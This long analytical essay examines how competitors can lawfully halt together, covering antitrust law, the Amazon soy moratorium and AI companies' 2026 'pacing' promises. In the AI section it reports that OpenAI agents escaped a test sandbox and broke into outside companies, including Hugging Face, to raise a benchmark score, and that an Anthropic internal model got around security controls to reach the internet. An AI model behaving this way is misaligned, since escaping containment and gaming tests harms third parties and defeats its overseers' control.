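This is a serious obstacle to a joint halt, because the companies would be arguing, much as the engineers did, that competition pushes them to do something dangerous. They would have a better chance with a common safety test that left each company free to decide what to build and sell. They could defend the test as a way of helping customers compare products.

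Acting openly and for a good cause does not make price fixing legal either. In 1983 about 100 Washington lawyers who defended poor people at the city's expense stopped taking new cases to demand higher fees. They announced their plan publicly and argued that better pay would mean better defence for their clients. The city soon raised the fees. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices, and the FTC cited this ruling in its case against Valassis to show that acting in public gives no immunity. Similar disputes continue. Brazil's competition authority has opened a case over soy traders' joint refusal to buy from newly cleared Amazon land, and American chatbot subscribers have sued four AI companies over their leaders' support for a slowdown.

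### Legal ways to stop together

Competing companies have three main ways to halt together without breaking American antitrust law.

Congress can exempt an agreement from antitrust law, as the cigarette makers asked, or ban the activity outright, as it did with their commercials. It has also created standing exceptions. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and members have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do within the agreement. A government could use such an agreement for a halt only if it were willing to treat the halt as a matter of national defence.

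A regulator can impose the limit itself if Congress has given it the power. Companies then need no promises from their competitors, and the rule also binds companies that would not have joined a voluntary agreement, at least within the country. The American companies that made CFCs cut production under such rules after 1987, without needing permission to agree among themselves.

Even without a new law or rule, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan in writing, and officials reply whether they currently intend to challenge it. The FTC gives advisory opinions in much the same way. In April 2020 the department took only days to tell medical suppliers that it did not object to their plan to coordinate deliveries of protective equipment during the pandemic. Those companies wanted to get more goods to customers, though, and a group that planned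 to hold products back would have a harder case to make.

A business review letter also offers limited protection. Officials can change their minds, and customers and state governments can still sue, which is why the cigarette makers had insisted on a law.

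## The Amazon soy moratorium

In July 2006 the companies that bought most of Brazil's soy jointly announced that they would stop buying it from newly cleared land in the Amazon. Competitors who jointly refuse to trade risk breaking antitrust law in Brazil, as in the United States, but Brazil's competition authority took no action against these companies until 2025. By then the moratorium had lasted 19 years, and the companies had monitored it farm by farm with satellite images.

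### The announcement of July 2006

In the year before the moratorium was announced, soy farmers expanded into more than 1,600 square kilometres of recently cleared Amazon land, according to UC Santa Barbara. In 2006 Greenpeace published an investigation, *Eating Up the Amazon*, and campaigned against the companies that sold or used the soy. Most soy ends up as animal feed and few shoppers had heard of the grain traders, so restaurants and supermarkets made better targets.

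McDonald's and several leading European food companies sided with Greenpeace. The Guardian (2006) reported that they would not deal with the four trading companies that dominated Brazilian production unless the traders could show that their soy did not come from illegally farmed land. The conditional statement here came from the customers, who threatened to stop buying.

No trader had much reason to respond alone. Suppose five traders each buy a fifth of a district's crop, and a tenth of the crop comes from new clearings. A trader that refuses this soy loses a tenth of its business, its four rivals each gain 2.5 per cent, and the farmers go on clearing forest. Traders also lend money to farmers, so it would probably lose borrowers too. If all five refuse, none gains on the others, and a farmer who clears forest for soy has no buyer.

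Two trade associations arranged this in a joint announcement on 24 July. ABIOVE represents companies that crush soy into oil and meal, and ANEC represents grain exporters. Their members included Cargill, ADM and Bunge from the United States, Dreyfus from France and Amaggi from Brazil. The traders in the pact bought about 90 per cent of the Amazon's soy, according to *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026). The same cut-off date applied to all of them, so none had to act before its rivals.

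The customers' threat also meant that a trader that carried on alone could lose McDonald's and the supermarkets, which made the choice more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. Halting also cost the traders little, because farmers had already cleared between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of land that they could use for soy instead. The area of soy in the Amazon more than tripled under the pact.

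The traders promised only two years at first. Greenpeace's *Soya traders agree moratorium on Amazon deforestation following customer pressure* (2006) welcomed the deal but warned that it would be a breakthrough only if real action followed. The parties kept renewing it for short periods, rather like Schelling's donors paying in instalments. In 2016 they agreed to continue until the government's own protection of the forest was good enough.

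The customers had objected to illegal soy, but the traders refused soy from any new clearing, legal or not. Brazil's Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to preserve 80 per cent of their land and lets them clear the rest. Farmers who had obeyed the law could therefore lose their buyers, and this later became the main argument of the pact's opponents.

### From satellite image to blocked farm

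The traders, Greenpeace, WWF and others ran the pact through a Soy Working Group. It checked compliance in seven steps.

1. The group set a cut-off date. This was originally 24 July 2006, the day of the announcement. The group later moved it to 22 July 2008 to match a date in the Forest Code, which in effect forgave two years of clearing.
2. Each year analysts used satellite images to find forest that someone had cleared after the cut-off.
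3. They checked which of those clearings had soy growing on them.
4. They matched the fields to farms, using the government's registry of rural properties.
5. The group added the offending farms to a list that every participating trader could see.
6. The traders stopped buying from those farms and financing their soy.
7. Independent auditors reviewed each trader's list of suppliers once a year.

The group also published an annual report on the areas in breach and in compliance, according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch 2021). Greenpeace, which had started the campaign against the traders, was now a member of the body that policed them, whereas the Soviet whaling fleets had for decades carried only their own government's inspectors.

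Identifying soy in satellite images takes some skill. In *Soy moratorium impacts on soybean and deforestation dynamics in Mato Grosso, Brazil*, Kastens, Brown and colleagues (2017) used satellite measurements of how green the land was through the year, along with nine years of ground observations, and classified land use correctly about 80 per cent of the time. But a clearing is much easier to see than the crop that follows it, and it stays visible for years, so a farmer who was missed one season could still appear on the list the next.

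The rule covered whole farms, which made it stricter than a ban on particular fields. A farmer with 1,000 hectares of soy who planted 50 more on newly cleared forest could lose the main buyers for the entire crop. Rausch and colleagues count the whole-farm rule among the reasons the pact worked, along with the single list, without which each trader would have needed its own costly system for tracing soy.

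Satellites can show where soy grows but not who buys it. A farmer on the list could sell to a local dealer, who might mix the beans with others and sell them to a trader in the pact. Auditors could check a trader's direct suppliers much more easily than the farms that supplied a dealer. According to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* (2022), only 45 per cent of traders wrote the cut-off date and the pact's rules into their contracts for soy bought indirectly.

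In 2018 farmers planted 882 square kilometres of soy on land cleared after the cut-off date, and some of that soy presumably reached the traders through dealers. But that land was cleared over a decade, and its area is little more than half that of the newly cleared land soy farmers had moved onto in the year before the pact.

### How much forest the pact saved

Holly Gibbs and colleagues (2015) found that nearly a third of new soy directly replaced forest when the pact began, but almost none did after the traders put it into practice. Farmers added roughly 6 million hectares of soy between 2008 and 2024, and only 4 per cent of that replaced forest. The share stayed low even between 2019 and 2022, when President Jair Bolsonaro's government was weakening environmental protection, so the pact probably had some effect beyond that of the police and inspectors.

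It is unclear how much forest the moratorium saved, because farmers could plant soy on old pasture while ranchers cleared new forest for cattle. Imaflora, a Brazilian conservation group, reported that deforestation fell by 69 per cent between 2009 and 2022 in the municipalities monitored under the moratorium, while the Amazon soy crop grew by 344 per cent (NewsNation, *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur*). But deforestation across the Amazon had been falling since its peak in 2004, two years before the moratorium, and the government had tightened its enforcement over the same period.

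Robert Heilmayr and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the pact's effect from the government's. They compared rates of clearing before and after the pact, on land that suited soy and land that did not, and in the Amazon and the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna that the pact did not cover. Better policing alone should have reduced clearing on both kinds of land. Any fall on Amazon land suited to soy beyond what the other comparisons would predict was probably due to the pact.

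The moratorium cut the yearly rate of clearing by an estimated further 0.66 percentage points, a 35 per cent reduction in the areas at risk. Over its first decade it saved about 1.8 million hectares of forest, give or take 0.9 million. Much of that forest stood outside soy farms, probably because land speculators had less to gain from clearing forest once they could no longer sell the land to soy growers at a high price.

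This method would overstate the pact's effect if the pact drove some farmers to clear land in the Cerrado instead, because the extra clearing there would make the Amazon look better by comparison. Rausch and colleagues acknowledge evidence that some of the pressure to clear land did move to the Cerrado.

Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, put the forest saved between 2011 and 2016 at 409,000 hectares, or 82,000 a year, close to the bottom of Heilmayr's range. They estimated that extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset about 53 per cent of that, leaving a net saving of about 190,000 hectares. Clearing moved easily because only a tenth of Brazil's forests lay in municipalities where committed companies bought more than three quarters of the soy. In the rest, companies without such commitments could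 buy a larger share of the crop.

Opponents of the pact deny that it saved any forest. Farm groups submitted a study by the Brazilian Institute of Competition and Innovation to the Supreme Court, but experts quoted by Repórter Brasil (2026) found faults in its methods. Aprosoja Brasil, the soy growers' association, pointed out that official alerts of Amazon deforestation fell by 37.5 per cent between August 2025 and May 2026, as the pact was falling apart. Those alerts cover clearing for every purpose, and farmers can take years to respond to a change in the market, so the drop is still weak evidence about the pact's effect.

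Some of the pact's defenders also have an interest in the result. Researchers from WWF and Greenpeace helped to write the 2026 article, which WWF's Swiss branch funded. They used Heilmayr's estimate to predict that ending the pact will lead to the loss of another 1.4 million hectares of forest over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. But Villoria and colleagues found that the pact had saved forest even after fully accounting for clearing that moved elsewhere in Brazil. The pact probably worked, but saved perhaps half as much forest as its supporters say.

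### The competition case

On 18 August 2025 the investigative office of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against ABIOVE, ANEC and 30 trading companies. The agriculture committee of the lower house of Congress had complained that they were acting as a cartel. Mano (2025) reported in *Brazil regulator suspends soy moratorium, orders probe of exporters* that the traders had ten days to suspend the pact or face heavy fines. If they had lost the case, each company could have owed up to 20 per cent of a year's turnover.

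CADE said the order was aimed at the pact's monitoring. Officials told the working group to stop collecting and sharing commercial information about soy, conducting audits, and circulating its lists and reports. They also told members to take the pact's documents off their websites. A trader could still have refused soy from cleared land, but it would no longer have known which farms the others were refusing or whether they were keeping their word.

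If traders had used the pact to hold down what they paid, farmers in the areas it covered should have received less for their soy. Rausch and colleagues compared those areas with nearby ones outside the pact and found no systematic difference in average prices. This is good evidence against price fixing, though average prices may not reflect the losses of farmers on the blocked list. The comparison also does not test the argument of Carlos Jacques, a CADE commissioner, that competitors who share details of their suppliers and sales volumes can weaken competition even if they never discuss prices.

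A federal judge suspended the order a week after CADE issued it (Santiago 2025, *Brazil federal court blocks CADE's revocation of Soy Moratorium*). On 30 September CADE's council upheld the order but postponed it until 1 January 2026 to allow talks. In November Flávio Dino, a Supreme Court judge, froze the CADE case and the related lawsuits while his court considered the wider dispute. One of those suits sought more than a billion reais in damages for farmers.

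Campaign groups suggested changing who handled the information. An early version of *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, by Rausch and colleagues, proposed that an independent body run the monitoring, or that the government publish a list of farms with no recent clearing. Each trader could then check the list on its own, without competitors exchanging commercial information. A 2023 decree already allows the environment ministry to publish such a list.

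### The tax law and the traders' exit

Mato Grosso, which grew about 85 per cent of the Amazon's soy when Kastens and colleagues studied it, opposed the pact with a 2024 state law. The law withheld tax breaks and public land from agribusiness companies that refused crops from land cleared recently but legally. The Supreme Court at first suspended the law. In April 2025 the judge handling the case let the tax clause take effect from 1 January 2026, reasoning that a state need not reward companies for demanding more than the law requires (STF (2025)).

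State auditors found that grain traders had received about 4.7 billion reais from the tax breaks between 2019 and 2024, including about 1.5 billion each for ADM and Bunge, according to The Star's *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact* (2025). Staying in the pact would have cost each of those two companies roughly 250 million reais (about $45 million) a year. Twenty years after customers made it expensive for traders to stay out of the pact, the state had reversed that incentive.

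In early January 2026 ABIOVE told the state government that it and many of its members were leaving the pact (Reuters, *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact*). The association said in a statement, translated by the Business and Human Rights Centre, that the pact had "fulfilled its historic role". European retailers urged the traders to keep to the rules. But China now buys more Brazilian soy than any other country does, and the traders evidently thought that offending European customers would cost them less than losing the tax breaks.

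The traders left the pact to protect their tax breaks, not because of cheating. Farmers did plant some soy on forbidden land, and dealers probably slipped some of it into the traders' silos, but the traders had not caught one another buying soy from blocked farms. Outsiders had not taken over the market either, and the traders who signed the pact expanded in the Amazon while it was in force.

The pressure came from soy growers, who had never signed the pact but were affected by it. Their association argues that the pact took away their legal rights without compensation. Rausch and colleagues reply that growers lost little, because most clearing after 2008 broke the Forest Code anyway. Soy farms across the Amazon could legally clear only about 60,000 hectares of remaining forest, less than 1 per cent of the soy area. Rausch and colleagues suspect that much of the opposition came from people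 hoping to profit from opening up new land. Even if they are right, the growers had allies in Congress and the state legislatures, where the traders had no vote.

By July 2026 Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão had followed Mato Grosso in passing such laws, and Pará and Goiás were considering them, according to *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* (Bouças, 2026). In June the Office of the United States Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law in a decision supporting a 25 per cent tariff on Brazil. It argued that the state gave its exporters an unfair advantage by discouraging companies from protecting the forest.

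### The ruling of August 2026

The Supreme Court sent the main cases to mediation early in 2026 and ruled on 12 August. It held that the moratorium was constitutional but that the states could deny tax breaks to companies in such pacts, and it ordered CADE to close its cases. Six judges backed the pact's legality and three thought CADE should decide the question (Richter 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). Dino said that nothing prevented private companies from agreeing on whom to buy from.

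The traders had therefore won the competition case seven months after they left the pact, but they showed no sign of rejoining it. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense (Sá Pessoa 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any new agreement that imposed the same restrictions. On 30 November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni 2026) still described the pact as abandoned.

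Most of the companies that left still have public commitments to reduce deforestation in their own supply chains. They do not use a common list, so a farmer turned away by one trader may find another that is less strict. Federal prosecutors run a separate scheme, the Green Grains Protocol, in which traders check their suppliers against a common standard and hire auditors to examine a sample of purchases. So far it operates only in Pará, though its supporters want to extend it nationwide. It targets illegal soy, as the European buyers had asked in 2006, and farmers can still sell soy from forest they cleared legally.

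## AI companies' promises to slow down if others do

The soy traders all stopped buying on the same date and shared one list of blocked farms, but technology companies have mostly announced their halts separately. An early example involved facial recognition software, which police use to compare a face in a photograph with a database of known people.

### Facial recognition in 2020

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests against racism in policing spread across the United States. Government tests had already shown that many facial recognition systems misidentified black people more often than white people. Three large technology companies announced halts in the second week of June.

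- On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. It set no condition for returning.
- On 10 June Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, hoping this would "give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".
- On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights".

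Microsoft's promise had an evidence condition, because it depended on a law. Amazon's halt had an end date, though the company also hoped for a law. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all acted within four days, though none made its halt depend on what rivals did. All three faced pressure from the same protests, and IBM's exit probably made it harder for the other two to say nothing.

The halts cost the companies little. Microsoft said it had not been selling facial recognition software to American police anyway. NEC of Japan and Idemia of France, both established suppliers to police forces, carried on. So did Clearview AI, a New York start-up that had copied billions of photographs from websites. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. Police could go on searching for faces much as before, because the companies that stopped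 were not the ones they mainly relied on. Congress had still passed no national law when Amazon's one-year halt was about to end, and Amazon extended it indefinitely.

### What the frontier companies promised before 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in its April 2018 charter that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the commitment would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

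OpenAI's promise depends on evidence that a rival is succeeding, not that a rival is holding back. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, much as DuPont judged the evidence on ozone. Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race by September 2026. OpenAI was still competing with it then.

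Anthropic made a stricter promise in September 2023. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models could do, regardless of what rivals did. Competitors soon published similar documents, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Supporters of these policies hoped that regulators would later turn the common practices into law, so they did not need every promise to be unbreakable.

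The companies then began to add conditions about their rivals' behavior. Anthropic's 2024 version contained a footnote allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without them. OpenAI gave itself a similar option in April 2025. These clauses are the reverse of a promise to slow down if others do, since one company's carelessness allows the others to lower their safeguards.

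In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause even if rivals did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy would therefore not require a company in second place to stop, however dangerous its models were.

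Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had given the plainest conditional answer a month earlier, when an interviewer in Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought he would. This was personal support for a pause, not a promise that Google would carry one out, and the condition would not have been met if even one company or country had refused.

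### The summer of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause if other companies near the frontier verifiably did so.

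Anthropic's promise was also conditional, with no date and no commitment to stop first. Its condition was better than the one put to Hassabis, because it covered only the companies near the frontier and required proof that they had stopped. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that rival companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, with no treaty obliging them to. No rival said it would stop, so Anthropic could carry on without breaking its word.

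OpenAI did stop training for a while that summer, because of an accident. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources into safety and had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, dates another delay to September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet.

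These reports may partly describe the same pause. Either way, OpenAI asked nothing of its rivals, and they announced no matching halt. A rival could easily treat such a pause as OpenAI's problem, since OpenAI's own systems had caused it.

In July, employees of frontier companies made their own appeal in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The statement said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

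The statement contains no promise, conditional or otherwise. It could still help in an assurance game, where each player needs to know that the others would rather stop together. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said he signed it because it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for doing so themselves, before the government got involved.

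### Twelve September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. He also feared that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

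His remedy, which he called pacing, was for companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. Unlike a pause, he wrote, pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also thought that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much.

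The difference matters when judging whether a company has kept its promise. A company has either stopped training or it hasn't, but one that slows down may still be moving fast, and outsiders don't know how fast it would otherwise have gone. Schelling found the same difficulty in the Marshall Plan's promises.

Amodei proposed three steps.

1. Each frontier company would give outside assessors, or embedded evaluators, continuing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever the others did.
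2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because of competition law.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify them.

His rivals replied within hours. Berkowitz reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time and that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

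Only Altman took up a particular step, calling embedded evaluators a great idea and saying OpenAI would do the same (Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He added that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Two days later he said that OpenAI would not wait for Congress or an antitrust exemption before starting. It had begun to write safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe, before any training run it expected to "significantly increase capability" (Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI*). Altman acknowledged that the shift towards safety would have a downside, but thought it worthwhile to keep people's confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*).

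### The accord and the second essay

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- monitoring of each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
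- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord doesn't limit speed or create any legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The same day, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and launched a range of products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

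The accord sets out how companies should supervise their models but doesn't limit how fast they can train new ones. In this it is closer to the cigarette companies' 1964 advertising code, which didn't limit the number of advertisements, than to their 1969 offer.

In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, the company would probably soon find out how hard it is to pace AI, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

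Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last would block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

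He also described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had begun working with embedded evaluators and had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. He would extend it if progress on safety fell short. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

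American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (quoted by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The 14-day wait is shorter, and if a company trained a new frontier model every 90 days, it would lengthen that cycle to 104 days at most. The delay would probably be less than 14 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

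Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would judge the evidence.

The main statements fall into these types:

| Date | Speaker | Promise | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI | Stop competing if a careful rival nears general AI first | Evidence condition |
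| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause if safety measures fall behind | Evidence condition |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Support a pause if everyone pauses | Bare conditional |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Delay if it leads the race and the risk is significant | Evidence condition, partly about rivals |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do | Bare conditional |
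| July 2026 | Employees | None; a request to the US government | Not a promise |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Admit embedded evaluators | Unconditional |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Controls, audits and regular meetings | Joint promise with no limit on speed |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Delay one model; wait 14 days after training others | Unconditional |

Nobody on the list made a matching halt, and nobody proposed a threshold clause of the kind that brought the Montreal Protocol into force.

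### Did rivals follow?

OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within two and a half hours. Eleven weeks after Amodei proposed common limits on the rate of progress, the companies had not announced any, and he was asking Congress for a law. Rivals seem to copy a step that one company takes alone much faster than they agree on a step they must all take together.

The events fit that description, but they do not show that the lack of a condition made the difference. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a speed limit, because a company loses some secrecy but can keep training at full speed. OpenAI was already partway to admitting evaluators, since METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, had recently investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their findings. After that attack, OpenAI also had a strong reason to show that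 outsiders could check its work.

Altman's reply was also only a promise. Anthropic's version gives embedded evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. The accord that OpenAI signed 17 days later requires only an independent auditor or evaluator, and a single visit a year could satisfy it. The earlier history of scaling policies gives some reason for caution. Rivals copied Anthropic's policy within months, but each company set its own limits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later loosened theirs.

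The autumn's model releases show little sign of a slowdown. In late October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped the ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Companies had probably started work on most of these models before 12 September, so the releases reflect decisions made in the spring and summer more than the effect of the essay. Pacing also allows new models by definition.

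A better measure would be how fast each company improves its models compared with its earlier speed. METR estimated this for Anthropic after looking at internal data and interviewing staff. A few weeks before the delay became public, METR reported that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News. At double speed, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier, but a company that delays one model by six weeks and otherwise keeps doubling its speed is still getting faster.

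Anthropic's delay is the closest thing to a test of whether going first works, but it is too recent to judge. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic wanted other companies to do the same. Later the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards for more powerful models and limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Both proposals are again steps for everyone to take together. OpenAI had delayed its own training in September, so it could also argue that it had gone first.

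Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although a newly listed share can move for many reasons. AI shares had fallen after the September statements, when investors feared that the whole industry would slow down.

### The antitrust problem

Amodei asked Washington in September for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, so that competitors could discuss safety without their conversations being used as evidence against them. Governments would only have to allow these talks, not take part. Constantin noted that the European Union could not grant such a waiver, because it abolished exemptions for individual agreements in 2004. Companies there must judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, and the only comparable guidance on standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability standards.

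On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. Cigarette makers had feared lawsuits from private plaintiffs like these in 1969.

To win the suit, the subscribers must prove an agreement, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis can say that each simply answered a public essay. The passengers who sued Delta and AirTran over bag fees lost on similar grounds. The subscribers can point out that the replies came within nine hours, and that the companies' employees had said no company would slow down alone. A court may see that as conduct that makes sense only if rivals do the same. The companies can answer that they were lobbying for a law, which competitors may do together.

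Anthropic's promises carry very different legal risks. Letting in evaluators and delaying its own model are decisions about its own business, like DuPont's exit from CFCs in 1988. Anthropic's June statement that it expects to slow down if its rivals verifiably do is riskier, because it makes its conduct depend on theirs. That is close to Harrington's test for an invitation to collude. Anthropic's best defence would be that it was calling for an international system run by governments. The form of promise best supported by game theory, with a date, a first move and a threat to resume, would carry the most legal risk if a company addressed it to competitors.

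The White House accord probably gives the companies little antitrust protection when they meet to discuss limits. In a 1940 Supreme Court case, oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Court held that the officials' approval gave no immunity because the companies had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. The president's signature on a voluntary accord would not replace an act of Congress either.

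Lawyers disagree about whether a new law is necessary. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In September, Altman said OpenAI could begin without either. He is right about anything a company does by itself, but not necessarily about a common limit on training, given the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers.

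### Should one company go first?

By autumn the frontier companies all said they favoured going slower, and critics asked why they did not simply do it. On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He also thought slowing down would help China, so he may not have wanted them to accept.

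The usual answer is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Connor Martin, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, so even sincere executives had a strong reason to keep going. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature on the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

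Amodei himself puts more weight on influencing rivals by example. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He calls this a race to the top. It could explain why rivals copied the scaling policy and the evaluators, both of which attract staff without slowing a company much. It is less clear that it would work for a halt, because a company that copied one would give up far more for its reputation.

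Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts the theory for a different reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, which draws its rivals into both races. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees this as a poor bargain. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei admits this but says that leaders have more influence, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has done so sometimes, but not always.

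The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued for something between an open-ended pause and waiting for everyone. One company would halt for a limited time and resume if nobody followed. The advantage is that the company knows in advance how much of its lead it could lose. A company that led by 12 weeks and halted for six would resume with a six-week lead if no rival responded. If a rival stopped after two weeks, the company would have lost two weeks of its lead and gained a joint halt. An open-ended halt that no rival matched would use up the whole lead in 12 weeks.

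Every frontier AI company now says it would like to go slower. If one stopped for six weeks and publicly invited the others to join, they would have to act on what they had said or explain why not, which would tell outsiders something that the companies' statements alone cannot.

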